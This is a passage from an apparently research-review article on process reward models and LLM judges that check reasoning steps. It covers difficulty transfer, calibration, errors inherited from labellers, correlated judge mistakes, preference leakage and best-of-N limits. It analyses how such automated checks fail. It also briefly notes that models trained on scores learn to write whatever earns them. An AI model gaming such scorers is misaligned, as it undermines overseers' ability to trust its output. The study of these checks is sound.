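| QwQ-32B, prompted, one step at a time | 81.5 | 75.1 |

Every judge does worse on harder problems, where errors are harder to find, but the size of the drop varies. Qwen's 72B scorer beats the prompted model on easy problems but loses to it on hard ones. The rollout-trained scorer can barely judge reasoning on Omni-MATH, so a good result on school problems wouldn't show that it works on olympiad problems.

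Jia and colleagues' method also shows that a setting chosen at one difficulty can be wrong at another. They use no step labels, only whether the final answer was right. The scorer estimates the probability $p_t$ that the trace has gone wrong by step $t$, and training combines these estimates into one probability for the whole trace:

$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_t p_t\exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\sum_t \exp(p_t/\alpha)}$$

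The smaller the constant $\alpha$, the more the most suspicious step dominates the result. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the result is 0.76 when $\alpha$ is 0.2, close to the highest value, and 0.39 when $\alpha$ is 2, close to the average. Raising $\alpha$ improved error-finding on the two hardest sets and worsened it on grade-school problems. Jia and colleagues used the MATH problems to choose a value of 1, so their scorer is a compromise that suits neither the hardest sets nor the grade-school problems.

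As problems get harder, a scorer's ability to select answers can decline less than its ability to find errors. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, as cited by Liu and colleagues, found that votes weighted by scorers trained on easier problems did 8 to 10 per cent better on harder ones than a plain majority vote. A scorer can help a vote by being slightly better than chance on each solution, but it has to be exactly right to name the first wrong step.

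There is less evidence about wording, and most of it concerns reward models in general. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Levine and others that tested a reward model on altered text. Its accuracy fell from 72.3 to 70.3 per cent when the questions were in other languages, and to 65.7 per cent when random words replaced some of those in the responses. In another study they cite, adding new scenarios or misleading material to AIME problems reduced performance by an average of 24.9 per cent on one set and 11.8 per cent on another. Those averages combine models that solve problems with models that score solutions, so the effect on scorers alone is unclear.

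### Traces written by another model

Models differ in writing style as well as in the errors they make. Liu and colleagues note that Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured steps, while Qwen models write longer responses. A scorer trained on one style may misjudge the other.

All the training traces in Lee and colleagues' study came from Llama-3.1-8B, but all four types of scorer gained more over the majority vote on traces from SmolLM3, a smaller model from a different family. For example, the generative outcome scorer gained 17 points on the SmolLM3 traces and 12 on the Llama-3.1-8B traces. This suggests that familiarity with the model that produced the traces is not the most important factor in how much a scorer helps.

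The strength of the model that wrote the traces seems to matter more than its family. On traces from Llama-3.1-70B, the discriminative outcome scorer gained 0.1 points and the discriminative process scorer gained 0.6. When Jia and colleagues used their scorer to choose among 64 solutions to MATH problems, it beat the majority vote by 12.6 points for a weak Mistral model, 4.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. In Chen and colleagues' code experiments, the mathematics scorer's gain fell from 4.7 points with the weakest model to 1.1 with the strongest.

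This is partly because a stronger model's majority vote is right more often, which leaves less to correct. But that can't explain the results for Llama-3.1-70B. The gap between its majority vote and the best possible selection was 18.2 points, the same as for Gemma-2-9B. The discriminative scorers closed more than 6 points of that gap on the Gemma traces but almost none on the Llama-70B traces. Even the generative outcome scorer's gain fell from 9.6 to 4.0 points.

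A 14B scorer may have trouble recognising the errors that remain when a much larger model answers the questions. If so, a scorer that works well today will become less useful as the models it judges improve, even if their style stays the same. This explanation is more likely than a problem with the step labels in the training data. Llama-3.1-70B also produced those labels and might have approved its own mistakes, but the outcome scorers never used the labels, and the discriminative one did no better.

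Liu and colleagues tested six process scorers with two models that generated the reasoning traces, and found that the scorers' relative performance depended on which model they were guiding. The scorer that performs best on one model's traces is therefore not a safe choice for another model's without a new test.

### Long reasoning traces and agents' records

Most of the scorers above were trained on solutions much shorter than the exploratory traces of reasoning models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, QwQ-32B-Preview was the only reasoning model among those that generated solutions. The mathematics scorer barely improved on QwQ's majority vote overall, and on one benchmark, BigCodeBench, both scorers did slightly worse than the vote.

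If scorers reward text that rethinks earlier steps, as in Chen and colleagues' example, this could help them judge traces from ordinary models, where rethinking may be a sign of careful reasoning. It would help much less with a reasoning model, which rethinks in both correct and incorrect traces.

Liu and colleagues also cite work on advanced reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. In that work, ranking a model's answers by its own internal signals gave final-answer accuracy at least 3.3 per cent higher than ranking them with an external process scorer. This suggests that the scorers missed information about these traces, although a model's confidence in its answer is weak evidence that its written argument is sound.

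AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching or editing files, and the records of those actions resemble mathematics solutions even less. Opening the wrong file is neither true nor false, and it may be a sensible way to find the right one. Builders have therefore changed what the score means. Liu and colleagues list AgentPRM, which rates an agent's steps for promise and progress. They also cite a study in which reward models fine-tuned on data from the target field improved search on agent tasks outside the training set. Like most of the evidence in this area, that study measures task success, so it doesn't show whether such a scorer can tell a careful agent from a lucky one.

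### Do the scores keep their meaning?

A user who accepts every trace above a fixed score needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 80 per cent of traces scored 0.8 are sound. Liu and colleagues warn that scores may lose calibration as the writing model improves. They advise treating scores mainly as rankings unless someone has checked their calibration.

A change of writer can upset calibration even if the scorer is as good as ever at separating sound traces from flawed ones. Suppose that scores are calibrated for a model whose traces are sound half the time. A score of 0.8 then means that such scores are four times as common among sound traces as among flawed ones. Now let a better model write the traces, 80 per cent of them sound. If sound and flawed traces each get the same range of scores as before, the true chances are these:

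| Score | Chance of a sound trace, old writer | Chance of a sound trace, new writer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 94% |

A threshold of 0.5 would now reject many traces that are more likely sound than not. A stronger model's errors may also be subtler, so that flawed traces get higher scores than before. This would have the opposite effect, making high scores less trustworthy. Without labelled traces from the new model, a user can't tell which effect is larger.

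Lee and colleagues' data suggest that process scorers are miscalibrated across subjects. The discriminative outcome and process scorers were about equally good at picking answers, which depends on ranking. But the outcome scorers got higher F1 scores when the team used a fixed threshold of 0.5 to classify answers as right or wrong. So the process scorers' ranking held up better than the scale of their scores, likely because the minimum step score tends to fall as traces get longer, whatever their quality.

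Generative scorers have their own calibration problem. Khalifa and colleagues observe that their scores cluster near 0 and 1, because they come from the probability of a word such as "yes", which is usually very high or very low. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 may then leave nearly the same traces accepted, and the score gives little indication of when a judgment is uncertain.

### Do prompted reasoning models avoid the problem?

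A prompted judge relies on what a general model already knows rather than on a narrow set of training labels, so in principle the same model can check a proof, a program and a contract. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* makes the strongest case for this approach. It prompts reasoning models to examine each step in turn, with the earlier steps as context, and converts the probabilities of the verdicts "1" and "0" into a score.

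With this method, QwQ-32B reached an average F1 of 79.3 on ProcessBench, one point above Qwen's 72B scorer, without any training as a judge. Taking a majority vote over eight checks of each step raised a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 82.8, and its score on Omni-MATH was still 80.3. This voting takes considerable computation, about 60 separate runs for a typical ProcessBench solution of seven or eight steps. For selecting answers, prompted reasoning models choosing among eight candidates did better than trained scorers choosing among 64, with a similar amount of computation. Their advantage was especially large on code.

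Liu and colleagues asked ten models whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct, and found that prompted reasoning models judged code at least as well as mathematics. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 86.9 per cent of the mathematics solutions and 92.9 per cent of the programs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 81.9 and 86.2 per cent. Switching on reasoning mode in the small model Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy on code from 69.5 to 81.3 per cent, but on mathematics only from 69.4 to 71.0 per cent.

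Models that were better at solving problems were also generally better at judging solutions. A prompted judge doesn't need step labels for a new subject, but it can therefore still transfer poorly if it isn't good at that subject. Today's strongest models know far more than the ones in these tests, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found them much better than small trained scorers at judging hard proofs.

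Both studies cover only mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers. Lee and colleagues' training data provide indirect evidence about economics, engineering and law. The team had QwQ-32B check whole MMLU-Pro solutions, then filtered its checks against the known results. They kept about 70 per cent of the checks in mathematics, 52 per cent in law, 51 per cent in economics and 37 per cent in engineering. These are not accuracy rates, because the team also removed overlong and badly formatted checks and then balanced the numbers of positive and negative verdicts. But the figures don't support the idea that a prompted reasoning model checks solutions equally well in every subject.

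Formatting alone can make a large difference. QwQ-32B produced about 7,000 usable step-by-step checks in law, compared with about 1,000 from the preview version released a few months earlier. Newer models probably have less trouble with formatting, but testing whether they find the faulty step in a legal or engineering argument would require lawyers and engineers to mark the errors by hand, as mathematicians did for ProcessBench.

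## Do judges built on a scorer repeat its mistakes?

Experts have labeled few reasoning steps outside mathematics, so developers often train new judges on labels from an existing scorer. Suppose that scorer misses half of all skipped steps, as Qwen's 7B scorer did in tests by Sun and colleagues. A judge trained on its labels could learn to miss the same half, nearly all skipped steps, or hardly any.

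### How errors get from a scorer to a judge

The upstream scorer may label the judge's training data. Lightman and colleagues trained smaller scorers on labels from their large one, and Zhang and colleagues used a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to produce the labels. The judge learns to predict these labels, including the wrong ones.

Filtering training data with a scorer can also pass its mistakes on to the judge, though less obviously, because the remaining labels may all be correct. Suppose people label the steps and the scorer only decides which traces to keep. If the scorer tends to reject sound proofs written in an unusual way, the judge will be trained on few of them and may reject them too.

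A judge and a scorer can also share errors because they share a base model, even if no labels pass between them. Models that start from the same weights have the same gaps in their knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' project, Qwen models wrote the training solutions, completed the rollouts, checked the steps and provided the starting weights for the scorers. Another Qwen model wrote the candidate solutions for the selection test. A bad argument that every Qwen model accepts could pass through all these stages.

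Finally, the scorer may label the benchmark used to test the judge. This hides errors that the judge and scorer share, though it doesn't add any to the judge.

### When errors fade and when they harden

A labeller rarely misses a kind of flaw every time. What the judge learns depends on how often the labeller passes that kind. Take a group of steps that the judge can't tell apart, and let $q$ be the share that the labeller marks as correct. If the judge gives them all the score $s$, its average cross-entropy loss is

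$$-q\log s-(1-q)\log(1-s)$$

This is lowest when $s=q$, so training pushes the score towards the labeller's pass rate. If the labeller passes 40 per cent of the cases, the judge learns a score of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it then rejects every case and does not repeat the labeller's error. If the labeller passes 60 per cent, the judge learns a score of 0.6 and accepts every case, so it always makes an error that the labeller made 60 per cent of the time.

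The argument holds only when there is enough data. If the labeller passes a flaw 40 per cent of the time and there are only ten examples of it, there is a 17 per cent chance that the labeller passes six or more of them, and the judge then learns to pass the flaw.

It also assumes that the judge can't distinguish the cases the labeller will pass from those it won't. If the labeller passes skipped steps only when the missing arithmetic is easy, and the judge can detect easy arithmetic, the judge will learn one rule for easy arithmetic and another for hard. It will then repeat the labeller's mistakes at the same rate.

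A further assumption is that the judge can tell flawed steps from sound ones. Suppose 100 steps look alike to it, but 90 are sound and 10 skip something essential. The labeller passes all the sound steps and 4 of the flawed ones, so it marks 94 as correct. The judge then scores every step at 0.94 and passes all 10 flawed ones, although the labeller caught 6 of them. This could easily happen with skipped steps. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the flawed solutions that Qwen's scorer passed had much the same step scores as sound ones.

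Hardening also depends on how the judge reaches its verdict. If a user raises the threshold to 0.7, the judge rejects the cases that score 0.6. A generative judge that writes one check and samples a verdict might pass about 60 per cent of the cases, as the labeller did. Taking a majority vote over several checks reduces random mistakes, but it makes a mistake more frequent when each check is more likely than not to make it. If each check had an independent 60 per cent chance of passing the flaw, a vote over nine checks would pass 73 per cent of the cases, and more checks would push the figure towards 100.

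If a judge that consistently misses a flaw then labels data for another judge, the new judge sees no examples of that flaw marked as wrong. False alarms can also fade or become entrenched in the same way.

### An experiment with factual questions

The best evidence for this pattern comes from question-answering models rather than judges. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A grader gave 1 point for an answer it accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore scored higher on average than "I don't know" only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time, the same 0.5 threshold as above.

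The effect of a judge's mistakes about single answers mostly disappeared on new questions, because the students had memorised the individual mistakes. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35 per cent of wrong answers, with no pattern for the student to learn. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 per cent of the student's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35 to 36 per cent on new ones.

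When judges rejected most correct answers to a whole kind of question, the students trained with them learned to refuse most such questions. Yue and Vance set four language-model judges to accept only 35 per cent of the untrained model's answers. The judges then accepted between 13 and 45 per cent of the students' correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and between 54 and 92 per cent of those about present-day states. The Llama students trained with these judges refused to name 89 to 98 per cent of the former-state capitals they had known, but only 1 to 6 per cent of the present-day ones. One judge rejected 46 per cent of the correct present-day answers, yet its student refused only 5 per cent. This split matches the argument's prediction, since the judges accepted less than half of the correct answers about former states and more than half of those about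 present-day ones.

Another part of the experiment fits less well. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly. Yue and Vance copied one strict judge's verdicts and changed only those on these 12 answers. When the judge rejected none of the 12, Llama refused to answer 31 per cent of the test questions about such capitals. It refused 85 per cent when the judge rejected four, and 97 per cent when the judge rejected all 12. Answering should still be worthwhile when the judge accepts eight of the 12. The judge's many other rejections had probably already pushed Llama towards refusing, so four more were enough. The Qwen student reacted more gradually, refusing 15, 41 and 76 per cent under the same three conditions.

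These results may overstate how rigid a judge trained on labels would become. Reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action with the higher reward, so a slight advantage can turn into a fixed habit. A discriminative scorer can keep an intermediate score such as 0.6, and only applying a threshold turns that score into a fixed rule. Yue and Vance also left open whether the pattern extends to longer, open-ended answers.

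### What is known about step scorers

Zhang and colleagues' work with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct comes closest to a direct test among step scorers. The table gives the percentage of flawed ProcessBench solutions in which each judge found the first wrong step.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labeller, prompted as a judge | 62.8 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 36.6 |
| 7B scorer trained on its labels | 44.0 | 33.5 | 24.7 | 22.3 |
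| 7B scorer trained on labels that rollouts confirmed | 72.0 | 68.0 | 55.7 | 55.2 |

The scorer trained on all the labels found 13 to 19 percentage points fewer errors than its labeller on every set, and passed slightly more sound solutions. This is roughly what hardening would produce on the three harder sets, where the labeller missed most of the errors. Hardening explains the GSM8K result less well, because the labeller found most of the errors there. If those errors were all of one recognisable kind, the scorer should have done better than the labeller. The scorer was a tenth of the labeller's size and may have been unable to tell many of the flawed steps from sound ones.

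These overall rates don't show whether the scorer missed the same steps as its labeller. Nobody appears to have measured that overlap, or to have trained a judge on a step scorer's labels and checked which of the scorer's mistakes it repeats. A good test would also train a control judge on labels with the same number of mistakes placed at random. If the first judge repeated more of the scorer's mistakes than the control did, the difference would measure how many it inherited from the scorer.

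Agrawal and colleagues' PRISM starts from the weights of Qwen's 7B scorer and still passes nearly half of the wrong steps in PRMBench. Without a version trained the same way from other weights, we can't tell how many of those mistakes came from Qwen's scorer, so PRISM can't settle the question either.

If Sun and colleagues' conjecture about rollout labels is right, the scorer also inherits mistakes from the model that completes the solutions. Their specialised judges rejected 74 to 91 per cent of circular arguments but only 18 to 49 per cent of solutions with missing steps, and the prompted models were also much worse at catching missing steps. But people struggled with missing steps too, so the difficulty of the task may explain the shared weakness without any inheritance.

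### Judges that do better than their labeller

In the last row of the table, a 7B scorer beats the much larger model that checked its training data. On Omni-MATH, the scorer found 55.2 per cent of the errors and the larger model found 36.6 per cent, although the scorer passed fewer sound solutions (83.0 per cent against 90.9). Zhang and colleagues had trained the scorer only on solutions where the larger model and the rollouts agreed about where the error was.

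The fading argument shows how such a filter can help. Suppose the labeller passes 60 per cent of a certain kind of flaw, an error that would normally harden. Rollouts pass only 30 per cent of these flaws, and the two make their mistakes independently. The filter keeps the 46 per cent of cases where they agree, made up of 18 per cent where both pass the flaw and 28 per cent where both reject it. The pass rate among the remaining labels is 39 per cent, so the judge can learn to reject the flaw.

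If rollouts also pass the flaw 60 per cent of the time, the same filter increases the bias. The two sources now agree on passing the flaw in 36 per cent of cases and on rejecting it in 16 per cent, so 69 per cent of the surviving labels pass it. An agreement filter therefore corrects a bias that only one source has but strengthens one that both share.

The filter doesn't explain the whole improvement in the table, since filtering brought no such gain over the labeller's verdicts on the team's first, smaller dataset. The released scorer in the last row was also trained on more data.

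Ding and colleagues report a larger jump with their SCAN method, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's ProcessBench score from 19.9 as a prompted judge to 59.1 as a trained scorer. In a smaller version of the experiment, a 1.5B model wrote and labelled all 101,000 training solutions, and the 7B scorer still reached 56.8. The labeller's poor judgement of steps didn't limit the scorer, because rollout labels draw on an answer key that the model doesn't have.

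*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can also become more accurate than its labeller without an answer key. Small models labelled data for larger ones on 15 language tasks, none of which involved judging reasoning steps. Training on these labels raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the small models' average of 79.2 per cent.

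Goel and colleagues then looked at the cases that the supervisor got wrong but a larger model trained on the true labels got right. The larger models trained on the supervisor's labels got 71.9 per cent of these right, so they had not simply copied their supervisors. This was partly because they could already answer many of the questions before that training. The training method also took their own confidence into account, which may have reduced the effect of bad labels.

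The models gained less when they resembled their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85 across models and tasks, and −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. If the same holds for judges of reasoning, a labeller from a different family than the judge would be better than an equally accurate one from the same family.

### How much a second judge adds

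A common safeguard is to ask a second judge and reject any step that either of them flags. How much this helps depends on how often both make the same mistake. If each judge misses a share $p$ of flaws, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two judges each miss 30 per cent of flaws and their misses are independent, 9 per cent of flaws are missed by both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, that share rises to 21.6 per cent.

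Two studies of general judges give an idea of how strongly judges' errors correlate in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is similar to checking whether a reasoning step follows, though the sentences are short and everyday. The right answer for each item was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026) followed the same approach with 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping data. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

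The table applies these correlations to two judges that each miss 30 per cent of flaws.

| Pair of judges | Correlation | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 9.0% |
| Least similar pair in Kohli | 0.16 | 12.4% |
| Different families in *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 16.1% |
| Average pair in Kohli | 0.39 | 17.2% |
| Same family in *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 20.1% |
| Most similar pair in Kohli | 0.60 | 21.6% |

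Even the most similar pair of judges would together miss fewer flaws than either judge alone, but they would still miss more than twice the 9 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The average can also hide a shared blind spot. If both judges miss 30 per cent of flaws because neither ever notices a skipped step, they miss the same flaws and the second judge adds nothing.

Adding more judges soon stops helping. Kohli measures a panel by the number of independent votes that would contain as much information, using the formula

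$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is their average correlation. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges someone adds, the figure can't rise above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were also worth only about 2.6 votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items from Kohli's data, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of these items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. But in *SynthAVE* the panel beat every individual judge, so a panel can still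 be useful when its members are alike.

Kohli may overstate the correlation for clear-cut errors. He deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and when the majority view is doubtful, nine models might all disagree with it for a good reason. But shared difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the lost accuracy on the main dataset, or around 14 per cent with a finer measure.

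In Yue and Vance's experiment, majority voting did not remove the judges' shared doubt about former-state capitals. A majority of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 in the training data, and the students trained on the majority's verdicts refused to give 85 and 95 per cent of the former-state capitals they had known.

### Why unrelated models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined why models make the same errors, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors overlapped more when two models came from the same company or had the same architecture.

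The models' errors also overlapped more when both models were accurate, even if the models had nothing obvious in common. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since accurate models would be "wrong" together on those questions. Still, the trend is a reason to doubt that stronger judges will catch each other's mistakes. As easy mistakes disappear, the remaining ones may be those that all the models make.

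Model names don't always reveal a shared origin. Kim and colleagues found that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the models. Distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, might explain such cases. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that models may agree because they inherited decisions through distillation or shared synthetic data, rather than because they reasoned independently.

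### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge's training can also affect whose work it prefers. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied small general judges trained on data from a large teacher such as GPT-4. These judges favoured the teacher's responses, whatever their quality. Adding a second, smaller model to the training reduced the bias. This is direct evidence that a judge can acquire a bias from its teacher, but it concerns a preference between responses, not missed errors in reasoning steps.

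In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect that occurs when the judge and the model under test have a common source. They trained two copies of a small model, one on responses written by GPT-4o and the other on responses by Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two copies. For each copy, the researchers calculated how much its win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeded its average win rate across both judges, as a percentage of that average. The leakage score is the mean of the two percentages. If two evenly matched copies each win 60 per cent of the time with their own teacher as judge and 40 per cent with the other, the score is 20 per cent.

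| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source was itself trained on the judge's responses | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the judge's preferences remained almost unchanged after passing through an intermediate model. But the effect doesn't always appear. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 instead of Gemini, the score was close to zero for both small models they tried.

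The form of the training data may matter most for process scorers. The scores above come from models that learned to imitate whole responses. When the small models instead learned only from the teacher's verdicts on which of two responses was better, the leakage score fell from 23.6 to 5.2 per cent. A step label is also a verdict, so a discriminative scorer trained on labels may pick up fewer of its labeller's preferences than a generative scorer trained on the labeller's written checks, though nobody has tested this on step scorers.

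Style accounts for some of the leakage. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style but keep their meaning, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Mathematical questions showed the least leakage of any type, presumably because taste matters less when a question has a definite answer. Preference leakage is therefore probably a smaller problem for scoring steps in mathematics than for grading legal or philosophical arguments.

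Goel and colleagues found a similar preference among judges and models with no teacher in common. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 41 per cent against 51. Goel and colleagues concede that this is a correlation. It could arise because a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for the right one will accept it from any model.

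### Tests that a copy can pass

Shared errors are hardest to detect when the upstream scorer also supplies the test labels. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 flawed steps, and the scorer wrongly labels 300 of them as correct. A judge that copies the scorer exactly gets a perfect score, although it misses 30 per cent of the flaws. A better judge catches 900 flaws, including 250 that the scorer missed. It scores lower than the copy because it catches only 650 of the 700 steps labelled as flawed, and the other 250 flaws it catches are counted as false alarms.

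Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one general model's answers to mark other models' work. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the wrong answers they shared as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it gave them no credit for correctly answering questions it had got wrong.

The effect may be modest on public leaderboards. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 judges the responses, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which they treated as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher with GPT-4 as the judge. Three models are too few for a reliable estimate, and the two leaderboards use different questions.

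ProcessBench and Hard2Verify largely avoid the problem because people marked the errors. Qwen's scorers could not have achieved their ProcessBench results just by agreeing with the model that labelled their training data. For most subjects outside mathematics, no such benchmark exists, and a language model is the cheapest source of both test and training labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that when models, tasks and evaluators develop together, they may adapt to one another while results under independent criteria stagnate or decline. High agreement between a judge and the scorer behind it would not show whether the judge had learned to recognise good reasoning or only to imitate the scorer.

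## What happens when a scorer is used to select answers or train models?

Benchmarks measure a scorer's average error rates on traces that were not selected by their scores. When someone samples many traces and keeps the highest-scoring one, flawed traces that the scorer overrates may be much more common among those kept. Training can make this worse, because a model rewarded for high scores learns to write whatever gets them.

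### The best-of-N ceiling

Agrawal and colleagues derive a limit for the simplest case, in which the scorer only accepts or rejects each trace and the user picks at random among the accepted ones. Let $p$ be the share of a model's traces on a problem that are sound, $a$ the share of flawed traces that the scorer passes, and $b$ the share of sound traces that it rejects. The scorer accepts any one trace with probability

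$$q=p(1-b)+(1-p)a$$

and a share $p(1-b)/q$ of the accepted traces are sound. With $N$ samples, at least one passes with probability $1-(1-q)^N$, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The chance of picking a sound trace therefore tends to

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a},\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{p}{p+(1-p)a}\quad\text{if } b=0$$

Suppose 40 of every 100 traces are sound, and the scorer passes all of these and 30 per cent of the flawed ones. It then accepts 40 sound traces and 18 flawed ones, so 69 per cent of the accepted traces are sound. Using the scorer to pick one trace from four samples raises the chance of getting a sound trace from 40 to 67 per cent. Drawing more samples adds almost nothing, because the share of accepted traces that are sound stays at 69 per cent.

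Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false alarms, by contrast, only slow the approach to the limit. If the scorer never passes a flawed trace, the user only has to keep sampling until one passes. With $p=0.4$ and a scorer that also rejects half of the sound traces, at least one trace passes 83 per cent of the time with eight samples and 99.9 per cent of the time with 32.

That conclusion holds only when there are no false passes. Otherwise, false alarms also lower the ceiling, because they remove sound traces from the accepted pool but leave the flawed ones. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Qwen's 7B scorer passed 32.2 per cent of the flawed solutions with right answers and rejected 20.7 per cent of the sound ones. With $p=0.4$, those rates give a ceiling of 62 per cent. The ceiling would be 67 per cent if the scorer had rejected no sound solutions.

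False alarms also matter when there are few samples. Iyengar (*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 2026) studied an AI agent that repairs software, with a language model checking its patches. When the agent made only one attempt at each problem, the share solved fell from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent when only patches scoring at least 0.5 were submitted. The checker had rejected some correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt.

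### Hard problems and repeated mistakes

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average $p$ across problems overstates how well selection works. If $p$ is 0.1 on half of the problems and 0.7 on the rest, the average is still 0.4. But with $a=0.3$, the ceilings are 27 and 89 per cent, which average 58 per cent, while the formula gives 69 per cent for $p=0.4$.

Iyengar gives an example of how much problems can vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B solved 128 MATH problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If they had all been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer on 96 per cent of them. The actual figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

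The scorer's mistakes can also cluster on particular problems. A model often repeats the same wrong argument, and a scorer that accepts it once will probably accept it again. Suppose a scorer passes every flawed trace on 30 per cent of problems and none on the others. Its average false pass rate is still 0.3. With $p=0.4$ throughout, accuracy tends to 82 per cent, which is higher than before, but selection does not improve accuracy on 30 per cent of the problems.

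Checking each answer several times doesn't reliably help. Iyengar found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call changed the accuracy of the selected answers by at most 0.3 points on those problems, but raised it by up to 4.8 points on GPQA's science questions.

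Uneven difficulty is especially risky when a developer trains on accepted traces. With $a=0.3$ and no false alarms, 31 per cent of accepted traces are flawed when $p$ is 0.4, but 85 per cent are flawed when $p$ is 0.05. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in real data. When human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts the problem had needed. Language-model judges underestimated how many passes were false. A developer who keeps sampling until every hard problem has an accepted solution will therefore collect many bad ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that when wrong answers are penalised, the best number of attempts can be three or fewer, even if computation is free.

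### Choosing the highest score

Most process scorers give graded scores, and users pick the highest-scoring trace instead of choosing at random among accepted traces. Iyengar shows that accuracy then approaches the share of sound traces at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the ceiling for an accept-or-reject scorer.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 traces, 400 of them sound:

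| Score | Sound traces | Flawed traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 380 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 562 |

With a threshold of 0.5, this scorer judges 94 per cent of the traces correctly, which would be an excellent result on a benchmark. If a user instead samples $N$ traces and keeps the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random, the chance that it is sound rises and then falls:

| Traces sampled | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
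|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pick is sound | 40% | 80% | 82% | 58% | 26% |

The limit is 20 per cent, the share of sound traces in the top row. Only ten of the 1,000 traces are in that row, so they barely affect the scorer's measured accuracy, but a large enough sample nearly always contains at least one of them.

With real scorers, accuracy usually levels off or declines slightly as the number of candidate solutions grows. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of solutions per MATH problem from 8 to 128, using a 3B Qwen model. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 73.8 to 90.2 per cent. Accuracy fell from 51.6 to 49.2 per cent with an outcome scorer, stayed at about 54 per cent with an ordinary process scorer, and rose from 53.0 to 56.6 per cent with their own scorer. At 128 solutions, all three still beat a majority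 vote, which was right 44.8 per cent of the time.

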